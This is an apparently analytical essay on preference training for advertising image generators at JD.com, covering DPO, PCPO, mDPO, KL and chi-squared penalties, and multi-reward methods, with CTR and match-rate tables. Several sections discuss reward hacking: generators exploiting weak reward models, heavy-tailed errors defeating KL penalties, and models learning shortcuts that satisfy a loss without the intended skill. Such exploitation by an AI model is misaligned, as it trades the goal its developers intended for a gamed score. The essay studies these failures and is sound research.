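### Reordered edits and real clicks

Zhang and colleagues trained their editing system on 68,704 pairs labelled with real clicks. Its prompt model might write "Replace the shelf with a dressing table. Enlarge the lipstick. Soften the light," and an image editor would then make those changes. The edits are independent, so their order should not affect the picture or the clicks.

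To test whether the prompt model had learned this, they took about 1,000 samples and shuffled the edits in each winning suggestion. They then calculated the preference that DPO implies for each suggestion, which is the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference model, adjusted for length. After plain DPO, the winning suggestion led the losing one by 0.0213, but shuffling reduced the lead to 0.0003, so almost all of the preference had depended on the order of the edits.

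Zhang and colleagues considered two remedies. The simpler one adds shuffled suggestions to the training data. The other, which they call Consistent Preference Optimization, adds a term to the loss:

L = L_DPO + λ · ( ln π(Y⁺) / |Y⁺| − ln π(Ỹ⁺) / |Ỹ⁺| )²

Here Y⁺ is the winning suggestion, Ỹ⁺ is the same suggestion with its edits shuffled, and |Y⁺| and |Ỹ⁺| are their lengths in tokens (words or parts of words). λ is the weight of the term, which was 1 in the main experiment. The term is zero when both versions have the same average log-probability per token, and it grows as those averages move apart. It contains no information about which edits attract clicks.

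All versions then went online at JD.com with the same image editor. The table gives the margins and the change in CTR relative to the original advertisements. Zhang and colleagues report no margins for partial shuffling.

| Training | Winner over loser | Winner over its shuffled version | Shuffled winner over loser | CTR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.0213 | 0.0210 | 0.0003 | +0.68% |
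| Shuffling in a third of the samples | – | – | – | +1.12% |
| Shuffling in all samples | 0.0316 | 0.0126 | 0.0191 | +1.29% |
| Consistency term | 0.0316 | 0.0119 | 0.0197 | +6.86% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the consistency term makes the prompt model attend to what the edits mean instead of their order, but something else must account for most of the difference in clicks between this model and the one trained with full shuffling. The two models are almost the same when measured by the margin of the shuffled winner over the loser, which was 0.0191 with full shuffling, or 97% of the value with the consistency term. Yet full shuffling achieved less than a fifth of the CTR gain.

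Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the gains were published without margins of error. If the roughly 20 million impressions were divided equally among the originals and the seven methods in the experiment, and the CTR was about 3%, each gain would have a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. The margin would be wider if products differed in how they responded. The three smaller gains could easily be equal, and plain DPO may have achieved nothing, but the 6.86% gain is well above the others.

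The margins may measure the wrong thing. They show how the prompt model ranks suggestions it is given, while the clicks depend on suggestions it writes. In the earlier experiments with text, how a model ranked suggestions was a poor guide to what it wrote. Two models could rank the same 1,000 pairs almost identically and still write very different edits for a new lipstick advertisement.

Changing the term's weight, λ, does not settle the question either. With λ at 0.75, the shuffled winner's margin over the loser fell to 0.0104, about half its value at λ = 1. With λ at 1.25, the reported margin is 0.0034, but the three margins in that row do not add up as they should, so one of them is probably a misprint. There are no click results for either weight.

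Alternatively, plain DPO may have made the prompt model worse, and the consistency term may have prevented the damage. The 0.68% gain after plain DPO looks suspiciously low, because the model had already learned from 101,699 examples of useful edits before preference training, and Gemini gained 5.52% without any such training. Zhang and colleagues did not include the prompt model from before DPO in their online comparison. Its CTR gain would show how much of the 6.86% came from preference training.

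## Preference pairs that keep the description and change the product

An ordinary preference pair in CAIG compares two descriptions for the same product. If "sports field" beats "bare shelf" for the running shoes, training makes "sports field" more probable for those shoes. The pair doesn't show whether a sports field suits shoes in particular or attracts clicks for any product. The same model weights produce the descriptions for the whole shop, so training on this pair can also make "sports field" more probable for the lipstick.

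Chen and colleagues therefore add a second comparison, which they call product-centric preference optimisation (PCPO). It keeps the winning description and changes the product information:

L_PCPO = −ln σ( β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x̃) / π₀(y⁺ | x̃) ] )

Here x is the product's photograph and text, x̃ is an altered version of them, and y⁺ is the winning description. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. CAIG adds the two losses with equal weight.

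The two logarithms, or log ratios, measure how much training has changed the probability of the description. A log ratio of +2 means the description is about 7.4 times as probable as in the reference model, and −3 means it is about a twentieth as probable. Suppose β is 0.1, the right product is the running shoes, the altered information describes the lipstick, and the winning description is "sports field".

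| Log ratio for the shoes | Log ratio for the lipstick | PCPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.474 |

In the first row, sports fields have become more common behind both products, and the loss is still at its starting value of ln 2. In the second row, they have become more common behind the shoes and rarer behind the lipstick, so the loss falls. DPO's loss on the shoe pair could be the same in both rows, because it doesn't depend on what the prompt model writes for the lipstick.

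### Dependence is not suitability

The third row shows a weakness that PCPO shares with DPO. The prompt model now hardly ever writes "sports field" for the shoes, even though it suits them. The loss is still as low as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the log ratios.

A more serious problem is that the reward model determines the winning description. If it scores the sports field higher for the lipstick, the lipstick becomes the right product and the shoes may supply the altered information. The loss then falls to 0.474 when sports fields become more common behind the lipstick and rarer behind the shoes. The description depends on the product as strongly as before, but the backgrounds are matched to the wrong products. PCPO rewards dependence on the product, and no part of the loss measures whether the background suits it.

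The suitability of the backgrounds has to come from the prompt model. Before preference training, judges found about 84% of its backgrounds suitable, so most winning descriptions were also suitable, and PCPO tied them more closely to their products. This works less well as training goes on. If unsuitable backgrounds win more often, PCPO ties those to their products as well.

PCPO helps against backgrounds that win for every product, but it does not reverse DPO's push towards them. Suppose sports fields win for both the shoes and the lipstick, and each product supplies the altered information for the other. The shoe pair makes a sports field more probable for the shoes and less probable for the lipstick, and the lipstick pair does the reverse. At the start of training these effects are equal and cancel, so only DPO's push towards sports fields remains for both products. CAIG may therefore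 still drift towards backgrounds that win everywhere, but more slowly than it would without the pushes towards product-specific ones.

### Masked photographs and swapped texts

Chen and colleagues alter the product information in two ways, without replacing all of it with another product's. One alteration randomly masks 75% of the product image, and the other replaces the product's text with that of a randomly chosen product. They want the altered version to keep something in common with the original, so that the comparison is hard enough to be useful.

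The title still identifies a lipstick when the photograph is masked, and the photograph still shows a lipstick when the title is swapped for that of an office chair. A dressing table would be a reasonable background in either case, yet the loss lowers its probability. The pairs therefore teach the prompt model something partly wrong about which backgrounds suit which products. Training on them makes more sense as a way to get the model to use both the photograph and the text, because a model that ignored the photograph would give the same description the same probability with or without the mask.

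A randomly chosen text can also describe a similar product. If a tenth of the products are cosmetics, about a tenth of the texts swapped in for the lipstick describe another cosmetic, such as an eye shadow, which also suits the dressing table. Choosing only products from distant categories would avoid this, but those swaps may be too easy to recognise.

### How many backgrounds still suited the product

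To measure suitability, Chen and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 products and generated backgrounds for them with each version of the prompt model. Experienced advertising professionals received the original photograph, the product title and the generated picture, and checked for three kinds of mismatch:

- **Scale:** the product and its surroundings have implausible relative sizes, such as a washing machine beside an oversized bottle of detergent.
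- **Scene:** the setting contradicts the product's use or cultural context, such as winter coats on a tropical beach.
- **Colour:** the product and background clash so strongly that the picture is unpleasant or the product less appealing.

A picture with none of these faults counted as a match. The match rate is the share of pictures that passed.

| Prompt model | Match rate | Mismatches per 1,000 pictures |
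|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without the e-commerce examples | 0.753 | 247 |
| CAIG before preference training | 0.842 | 158 |
| After five epochs of DPO alone | 0.597 | 403 |
| After five epochs of DPO with PCPO | 0.798 | 202 |

Five epochs of DPO more than doubled the number of mismatches and left the prompt model worse than a LLaVA that had not been trained on the e-commerce examples. Adding PCPO prevented about four fifths of the decline in the match rate, which still fell by 4.4 percentage points.

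With 1,000 pictures per model, the two training methods differ by 20.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points if the samples are independent. Chance in the choice of products can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The 4.4-point decline under PCPO has a margin of about 3.4 points, so it is probably real too, though it could be anywhere from one point to nearly eight. If every model received the same 1,000 products, as seems likely, these margins are probably somewhat too wide.

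However, they cover only the sampling of products. Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and another run with PCPO might have ended a few points higher or lower. They also don't report how often the judges agreed or whether the judges knew which model had produced each picture. Disagreement about what counts as a colour clash could easily matter for a four-point difference, but hardly for a twenty-point one.

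The two methods also trained for the same number of epochs, but they may not have changed the prompt model by the same amount. A method that learned less from the reward model would keep a higher match rate just by staying closer to the starting model. Comparing the methods at the same predicted CTR or the same KL divergence could rule this out. PCPO probably did not just learn less, since its online CTR was higher.

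Chen and colleagues also trained one version without the text swap and another without the masking. Both performed between DPO and the full method, so each alteration seems to help on its own and the two together help most. These versions do not test whether the altered information needs to resemble the original. An experiment with other kinds of rejected input, in models that answer questions about pictures, comes closer to testing this.

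### The same answer under another picture

PCPO's loss has the same form as one that Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced for multimodal language models in *mDPO* (2024). They had noticed that preference training barely used the pictures. They trained Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a picture, a question and two answers. When they removed every picture from the training data, the model did about as well as it had when trained with pictures, or even slightly better, on a test of how accurately it answered questions about pictures.

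They call this an unconditional preference. The model learns which kind of answer people like, whatever the picture shows. A prompt model fails in the same way when it learns to write "sports field" whatever the shop is selling.

Their remedy keeps the preferred answer and contrasts the original picture with a worse one. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of worse picture and used 300 test cases to measure how many of the model's answers mentioned objects that were not in the picture.

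| Training of Bunny | Answers with invented objects |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| DPO | 44.3% |
| mDPO with a random other picture | 40.7% |
| mDPO with a crop of 20–50% | 33.7% |
| mDPO with altered copies of the picture | 32.3% |
| mDPO with a crop of 0–20% | 27.0% |

The random pictures did badly because, according to the mDPO paper, they are "too easy to identify". On this test they did no better than leaving out the picture comparison, which gave 40.3%. On a second test, where GPT-4 scored answers from zero to six, random pictures produced about three quarters of the improvement that the best crops did. Easy contrasts can therefore help, but harder ones seem to work better.

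This is a problem for PCPO's random text swaps, and the remedy doesn't transfer well. A small change to a picture, such as replacing a dog with a cat, can make a factual answer wrong, but a small change to a product usually leaves the background suitable, as with the lipstick and the eye shadow. The contrasts that are hardest for the prompt model are therefore also the most likely to teach it something false.

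mDPO also has a third loss term, an anchor, which PCPO lacks:

L_anchor = −ln σ( β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − δ )

With δ at zero, the default in mDPO, the anchor term penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the term is 0.598 when the log ratio for the shoes is +2 and 0.854 when it is −3. It therefore has different values for the second and third rows of the first table, which PCPO treats as equally good. Without the anchor term, the share of Bunny's answers with invented objects rose from 27.0% to 34.3%.

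### One picture, right and wrong labels

*Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to image generators. Its method, CCA, pairs each picture with its correct label, such as "dog", and with a wrong label from another picture in the same batch. Training raises the picture's probability under the correct label and lowers it under the wrong one. CCA was meant to make generators follow their labels without a large extra calculation for each picture, and it did not involve clicks.

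CCA uses a separate loss term for each label. The same experiments tested the DPO form, which, like PCPO, contains only the difference between the two. Picture quality was measured with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID indicates a better generator.

| Training | FID of LlamaGen-L | FID of VAR-d24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00 | 6.20 |
| DPO form | 61.69 | 7.53 |
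| CCA | 3.43 | 2.63 |

LlamaGen-L collapsed when trained with the DPO form, even at the best of four values of β. The probability of the correctly labelled pictures fell throughout training, which may explain the collapse. The third row of the PCPO example shows the same failure on a smaller scale.

CAIG did not collapse in this way. Its prompt model also trains on ordinary DPO pairs and writes new descriptions in every epoch, while the generators in these experiments trained on a fixed set of pictures. Bunny also improved when trained with changed pictures and no anchor. The DPO form therefore does not always fail, but adding an anchor to PCPO seems an easy precaution.

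The theory behind CCA also gives a more exact meaning to dependence. With unlimited capacity and equal weight on the two terms, the quantity that its loss learns is

ln( p(y | x) / p(y) ),

where p(y | x) is the probability of an output under its own condition and p(y) is its probability over all conditions. Suppose a prompt model writes "dressing table" for 20% of lipsticks and 1% of all products. The result is ln 20, or about 3.0. If it writes "plain white backdrop" for 30% of lipsticks and 30% of all products, the result is zero, although a white backdrop suits a lipstick perfectly well.

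PCPO uses a different loss, but it also favours backgrounds that are specific to a product, so it might steer the prompt model away from simple backgrounds that suit almost anything. The match rate would not show this shift, because a dressing table and a white backdrop both pass.

### A term that no longer cancels

The normalising term β · ln Z(x) cancels in DPO only because both descriptions are for the same product. PCPO changes the product information, so the difference in reward becomes

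r(x, y⁺) − r(x̃, y⁺) = β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x̃) / π₀(y⁺ | x̃) ] + β · [ ln Z(x) − ln Z(x̃) ].

PCPO's loss omits the last term. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) objects to this omission in methods that compare one answer under two pictures, and the objection applies equally to comparing one description under two versions of a product. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) adds that the missing term varies between training examples and shifts the point at which the loss treats a preference as satisfied.

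If the missing term were 0.5 for the shoes and the altered information, the formula would already imply a 62% chance of the right preference before any training. PCPO's loss would start at 50% and push harder than the theory requires. With a missing term of −0.5, it would push too little. Chen and colleagues do not measure anyone's preference between the two versions. They assume that the description belongs with the unaltered product. The loss can still be useful for training that association, but it must be justified by the match-rate test and not by DPO's derivation.

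### Using the product or spotting the mask

A prompt model could lower PCPO's loss without learning anything about lipsticks, by detecting masked photographs and making the winning description less probable for them. It could do the same when a photograph and a title contradict each other. Neither case occurs in a shop's normal product data, so what the model learned would be useless there.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that, under methods such as mDPO, a model can reject a cropped or noisy picture because it looks unrealistic, without attending to the details that the answer mentions. Their alternative uses over 11,000 pairs of similar pictures, with a correct text for each picture. For example, one picture might show a dog and the other a cat. Training makes the dog text more likely given the dog picture and less likely given the cat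 picture, then does the reverse for the cat text.

Because each picture is right for one text and wrong for the other, the model can no longer succeed by always rejecting the same one. The trained model improved by over 20% on tests for invented visual details, and its gains were larger on tests where the picture mattered more. The main comparison with mDPO changed both the loss and the training data, so it does not isolate the benefit of symmetry.

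A shop could build similar pairs from complete products. The lipstick's photograph and text would go with "dressing table", and the shoes' photograph and text with "running track". Each description would serve as the wrong one for the other product. There would be no masks, so a model could not rely on detecting them. Someone would still need to check that each description suits its own product and not the other.

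*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) provides direct evidence that models can detect obvious damage to a picture without being good at checking what it shows. It tested models that inspect parts of a picture while answering a question, and replaced those parts with blank images, noise or random crops. Accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family fell much less with blank images than with random crops, because the models detected the blanks but were misled by the plausible crops. A photograph with three quarters masked is probably closer to a blank than to a plausible crop.

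Preference training can even make a model rely less on the picture it is given. In *To See or To Please* (2026), DPO trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer answers it had given with the full picture over those it had given without one. Accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but a measure of answering without relying on the picture rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. The model had learned to imitate the preferred wording. These pairs changed the answer and not the picture, so the result is stronger evidence against ordinary DPO than against PCPO.

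Higher scores do not rule out the problem either. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with GRPO and found that its benchmark score improved while its ability to read information from pictures fell below its starting level. In a shorter comparison with a seven-billion-parameter model, that ability improved slightly. CAIG's prompt model is about as large as the seven-billion-parameter model, but it is older and has a different task, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

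For PCPO itself, the match-rate test is better evidence because the judges saw pictures made from complete photographs and correct texts. Backgrounds for these ordinary products deteriorated far less with PCPO than with DPO alone. If the prompt model had learned only to recognise altered inputs, they should have deteriorated about as much in both cases.

But PCPO also raises the probability of the winning description for the right product, much as an anchor would. Since the winners were mostly suitable at first, this could have preserved the match rate even if the prompt model learned nothing from the altered inputs. In the mDPO experiments, adding only the anchor to DPO reduced the share of answers with invented objects from 44.3% to 40.3%, while adding only the changed pictures reduced it to 34.3%. Nobody has published the same comparison for CAIG.

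### Changing the poster instead of the product

*AutoPP* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2025), another project at JD.com, keeps the product fixed instead. It makes whole posters, with a background, advertising text and a layout, and builds each preference pair by replacing one of these elements and leaving the other two unchanged. The team displayed the posters at random for ten days, with at least 50 users seeing each one, and built 50,000 pairs from the clicks. The clicks therefore show which background, text or layout did better for a given product, such as a lipstick, but not whether the same background would do equally well for another, such as a pair of shoes.

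AutoPP's training method, isolated direct preference optimisation (IDPO), gives the tokens of the replaced element five times the weight of the rest. If the background is replaced and takes up 40 of a poster plan's 100 tokens, its share of the total weight rises from 40% to 77%. In a one-week online test on 10,000 products, IDPO raised CTR by 4.49% over the same poster generator before preference training, while ordinary DPO on the same pairs raised it by 3.10%.

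Fan and colleagues credit the isolation of elements for this difference, but DPO used the same single-element pairs. Any part of the plan before the replaced element is identical in both posters, so it already cancels in DPO's loss. IDPO also divides by the total weight, which changes how strongly each pair affects the model and could account for some of the gain. The published results don't include the number of impressions or a margin of error.

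When AutoPP creates alternatives, it asks GPT-4o for a different background that still suits the product, so a running track should seldom appear in the preference pairs for the lipstick. CAIG could also use this sensible precaution. However, it doesn't control what the poster generator produces after training, and Fan and colleagues don't report a match rate.

A preference can also be tied to the wording of a prompt. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators on human preferences, not clicks, and gives more weight to the regions of a picture that correspond to words in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, a legible number counts for more than a change in the background texture. In a blind study, raters preferred the results to those of ordinary preference training in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. In an advertising system, this could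 help the image model draw the scene in the prompt, whether that is a dressing table or a running track, but it would not help the prompt model choose a scene that suits the product.

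## Other limits on the generator

PCPO ties a background to its product, but it doesn't limit how far training can move the prompt model. The KL penalty discourages that movement. Shops can also stop training early, combine several rewards, use rewards that are harder to exploit, keep part of the picture fixed, or check the pictures afterwards.

### How far to let the model move

Suppose the reward model's scores for the reference model's lipstick pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible model raises the average score by 1/β and reaches a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) from the reference model. Halving β therefore doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the divergence. For example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 increases the gain from one standard deviation to two and the divergence from 0.5 to 2. A model that has moved further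 from the reference model is more likely to produce pictures unlike those in the click log.

Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Neither method changes which images the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates running tracks as backgrounds, a shop selling lipsticks that stops after two rounds instead of five will get fewer images with tracks, but still more than before training.

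The shop also has to know when to stop optimising. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tested whether the scores can show when damage begins. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on four rewards at once and generated 50 pictures from one prompt at each checkpoint. Human experts saw damage caused by the reward model HPS from step 200. At that point the average HPS score had barely changed, from 0.256 to 0.253. The KL divergence of the HPS scores from a reference distribution had jumped from 9.2 to 20.0, but the divergence for the other three rewards had jumped too, so this measure did not show which reward caused the damage. By step 300 the HPS divergence had dropped to 5.3, lower than before the damage began.

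The same project therefore uses GPT-4o to check the pictures every 100 steps. If GPT-4o finds damage, the system removes the reward model responsible and goes back to an earlier copy of the generator. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases, and each check cost 1.5 cents. In the main run, the system removed HPS at step 200 because of stripes and over-saturated colours. It removed CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its text, at step 600 because of blurred detail.

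A shop could do the same with the match rate by having people judge 200 backgrounds after each round and going back a round if the rate falls. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the shop would notice a fall from 84% to 60% but could easily miss a fall of four points.

### When a small divergence hides a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger. The generator can then raise its average score without limit, while barely increasing its KL divergence, by occasionally producing a picture whose score is vastly too high.

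The next table compares two invented reward models. The probability of an error above t is e^(−t) in the first, an exponential tail, and 1/t³ in the second, a heavy tail. Each row shows a different way to raise the average score by about 1 or more without improving any picture.

| Size of the error | Share of such pictures after training | KL divergence, exponential tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
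|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the score's errors have an exponential tail, a given gain in score requires no less KL divergence when it comes from larger errors. If the tail is heavy, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the errors grow, because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of how rare a picture was before optimisation.

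The proof treats the score as the true reward plus an error with no upper limit. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues show that optimisation under a weak enough penalty raises the true reward. The language reward models they tested looked light-tailed. CAIG has further protection because DPO does not use the size of a win. The result matters more for methods that use the raw score, such as DRaFT. But even without a heavy tail, the generator can still put the lipstick on a running track, because a small error that always raises the score for tracks is enough.

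Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

The χ² divergence squares each picture's new probability and divides by the old one, so making a very rare picture common brings a very large penalty. For the heavy-tailed reward model in the table, χ² is about 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows, while the KL divergence falls.

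The theory assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the reference model's outputs, and that both have finite variance. Write ΔJ and ΔĴ for the changes in the average true reward and the average proxy, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔJ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ ΔĴ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward must have improved, whatever form the reward model's errors take.

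This guarantee is very narrow when the reward model is weak. CAIG's pair accuracy implied a correlation of about 0.27. Choosing the better-scoring of two pictures then gives a χ² of 1/3 and a predicted gain of 0.56, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.03 standard deviations. For the best of three, χ² is 0.8 and the predicted gain is 0.85, and the formula guarantees nothing. The true reward may still improve, as it would if the errors were ordinary noise, but the correlation alone is not enough to guarantee it. Chen and colleagues also measured pair accuracy on existing advertisements, so even the guarantee for the best of two depends on the untested assumption that the correlation is the same for the reference model's pictures.

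Laidlaw and colleagues compared the χ² and KL penalties in four realistic settings, including one with a language model, and χ² prevented reward hacking better. None of the settings involved image generation.

### Several rewards at once

Engineers can also add rewards for qualities the first reward leaves out, instead of limiting the generator's movement. *ICG* (Bian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to generate personalised cover images for short videos and films. The system feeds the title, an existing cover and a user profile into a multimodal language model and an adapter, a small add-on network that steers Stable Diffusion. Training changes only the adapter and its connecting layers. The loss has four parts: HPSv2 for colour and completeness, PickScore for general appearance, a personal reward trained on user behaviour, and a term that keeps the picture close to its caption.

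Each part has a weight of 0.25, but equal weights don't give rewards equal influence if their scales differ. If one reward varies by 0.01 between typical pictures and another by 1, the second has a hundred times as much effect on the total. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) combined HPSv2, a beauty score and PickScore with weights of 2, 0.05 and 10.

The personal reward model's pairs compare different videos or films, not two covers for the same one. Its reported accuracy is far higher than CAIG's, at 85.2% on the video data and 86.2% on the film data. Accuracy was 53.8% and 54.1% with the image alone, and 74.6% and 78.3% with the image and the user profile. The model seems to predict mainly which video or film a person likes, but the generator can only change the cover.

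Bian and colleagues tested the effect of removing different parts of the loss. On the video data, a beauty score fell from 4.87 to 4.45 without HPSv2 and PickScore, to 4.54 without the personal reward and to 4.71 without the caption term. In example pictures, training on the caption term alone produced distortions. Adding HPSv2 made the pictures more realistic but could exaggerate the contrast, which PickScore then softened. A hundred volunteers rated the covers 2.42 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.15 for the best competing method. Nobody has tested whether users click on the covers more.

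Combining several rewards protects against the errors of any one of them only if their errors differ. HPSv2, PickScore, the personal reward and the caption term all build on CLIP. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that preference models built on CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, score richly detailed images too low. Averaging several such models would keep that bias.

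### A ceiling for each prompt

The Pareto-guided project attributes reward hacking partly to the fact that the highest score a good picture can reach varies between prompts. Suppose the best sensible background for a lipstick scores 0.9 and the best for a box of screws scores 0.6. If training pushes both towards 0.9, the generator can raise the screws' score above 0.6 only by exploiting the reward model.

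The project traces the problem to a loss of the form

L = C − Σ w_k · R_k,

where R_k are the rewards, w_k their weights and C a target shared by all prompts. But C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and training would proceed in exactly the same way with any other value. The actual problem is that the loss keeps rewarding higher scores indefinitely. A separate target for each prompt helps only if the pressure stops once a picture reaches it.

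The method sets such targets by generating 50 pictures per prompt before training and finding the Pareto front. A picture is on the front if no other picture scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose three lipstick pictures score (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4) on two rewards. The first two are on the front, and each beats the third on both rewards. Training then moves weaker pictures towards the front using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total movement.

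The table shows how often the trained generator's pictures scored higher, or lower, than the untrained generator's on all four rewards at once.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| HP, the best single reward | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum of the four rewards | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum with prompt-specific targets | 13.7% | 3.5% |
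| A separate target for each reward | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt-specific targets alone barely helped. The front without GPT-4o's checks reached 7.4% in the first column, and adding the checks raised this to 14.9%. Removing bad reward models therefore seems to matter at least as much as the targets. People preferred the full method's pictures in 76% of comparisons with the untrained generator and 61% of those with the generator trained on HP alone.

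The system removed the two rewards that were worst at predicting human preferences, CLIP (60.3% accuracy) and HPS (72.9%), and kept ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%). CAIG's click model scored lower than all four, at 58.6%, but a direct comparison is unfair because click labels are noisy.

The reward models' mistakes also affect the ceilings. Even if the untrained generator seldom puts a running track behind a lipstick, it may well do so at least once in a set of 50 pictures. If the reward models score that picture too highly, it joins the front and becomes a target. After removing the weak rewards, the system also replaces the fixed front with the best pictures from the current generator, so the ceiling can rise during training.

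### Rewards that survive a small change

A faint texture that raises a picture's score may stop working if the pixels change slightly. Kim and Sim use this to make a reward model harder to exploit without retraining it. They replace the ordinary reward r(x) with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of the picture x:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here δ is a change to the pixels and ρ is the largest change allowed (not the correlation from the previous formula). Checking every possible change would be far too slow, so the method takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.

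Suppose one lipstick picture scores 0.80 but drops to 0.50 after an invisible change, while another scores 0.75 and drops only to 0.72. Ordinary training favours the first picture, but training on r̃ favours the second. The size of the drop is the reward's sharpness at that picture. Kim and Sim also shift the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then calculate the update using the shifted weights.

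One experiment tested whether sharpness matters by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracking sharpness alongside scores from two other reward models. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

The comparison of training with and without the method is more convincing. The table shows results for three gradient-based training methods on one of the two test sets.

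| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 |
| DRaFT with flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 |
| ReFL with flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 |

AlignProp alone raised the score it trained on but lowered PickScore, a pattern consistent with reward hacking. With the flattened reward, both scores rose. The method therefore does more than restrain optimisation, since it also improved the score being optimised. It also doesn't always keep the generator closer to its starting point. In one test, it reduced the distance between the trained and untrained generators' pictures from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL, but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for a fourth method, DRTune. Kim and Sim acknowledge that they relied mainly on reward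 models for evaluation and that their human study, with 17 raters, was too small for firm conclusions.

Flattening helps against textures but not against unsuitable scenes. Slightly changing every pixel doesn't remove a running track from behind a lipstick, so if the reward model overrates that scene, the flattened score stays high too. The method also needs gradients from the reward to the image model, and CAIG doesn't use those gradients. Kim and Sim leave an extension to DPO for future work.

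### Keeping the product's pixels

CAIG's mask restores the original product photograph at every denoising step, so the generator cannot recolour the lipstick or reshape its tube, however much the prompt model changes. Other approaches have trouble preserving the product. Chen and Yang write in *RefAdGen* that existing techniques either need extensive fine-tuning for each product image or struggle to reproduce different products faithfully.

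The protection is slightly imperfect. The replacement takes place in Stable Diffusion's compressed form of the image, where each cell stands for a block of eight by eight pixels, and converting the result back into a picture can alter fine print or edges. A shop that needs the exact pixels has to paste the photograph in again at the end.

The mask keeps the product's pixels unchanged, but it does not control how the product relates to its surroundings, so the relative scale can be wrong. For example, if a lipstick 7.5 centimetres long takes up 200 pixels, a mirror 150 pixels high standing beside it appears to be less than 6 centimetres tall, which is unrealistically small.

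The mask also doesn't ensure that the scene and colours suit the product. It allows a running track as readily as a dressing table, because both lie entirely outside it. A red lipstick keeps its exact shade even against an orange wall that clashes with it. Fixing the product's pixels can make a mismatch worse, since the lipstick keeps its even studio light when the background shows a low sun at dawn. The image model can also draw a second cap or a longer tube just outside the mask, which would make customers think the product has a different shape.

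### Automatic checks

A checker can reject such pictures after the generator has made them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2024) built one for *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*. They trained a network on over a million generated advertising images that people had labelled as usable or faulty, with faults such as a wrong size or an invented product shape. The network inspects new pictures, and the system generates another whenever one fails.

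*Design Your Ad* later compared this system, under the name ReliableAd, with others on 500 products. It presents Uni-AdGen, a single model that produces the image and text of an advertisement. People judged whether each picture kept the product's structure and had a sensible layout. In the first three rows, the language model Qwen2.5-VL wrote the background descriptions.

| System | Usable pictures | ImageReward |
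|---|---|---|
| ReliableAd | 95.2% | −1.516 |
| PosterMaker | 90.8% | −1.399 |
| Flux-Fill | 86.8% | −1.311 |
| Uni-AdGen | 92.6% | −1.244 |

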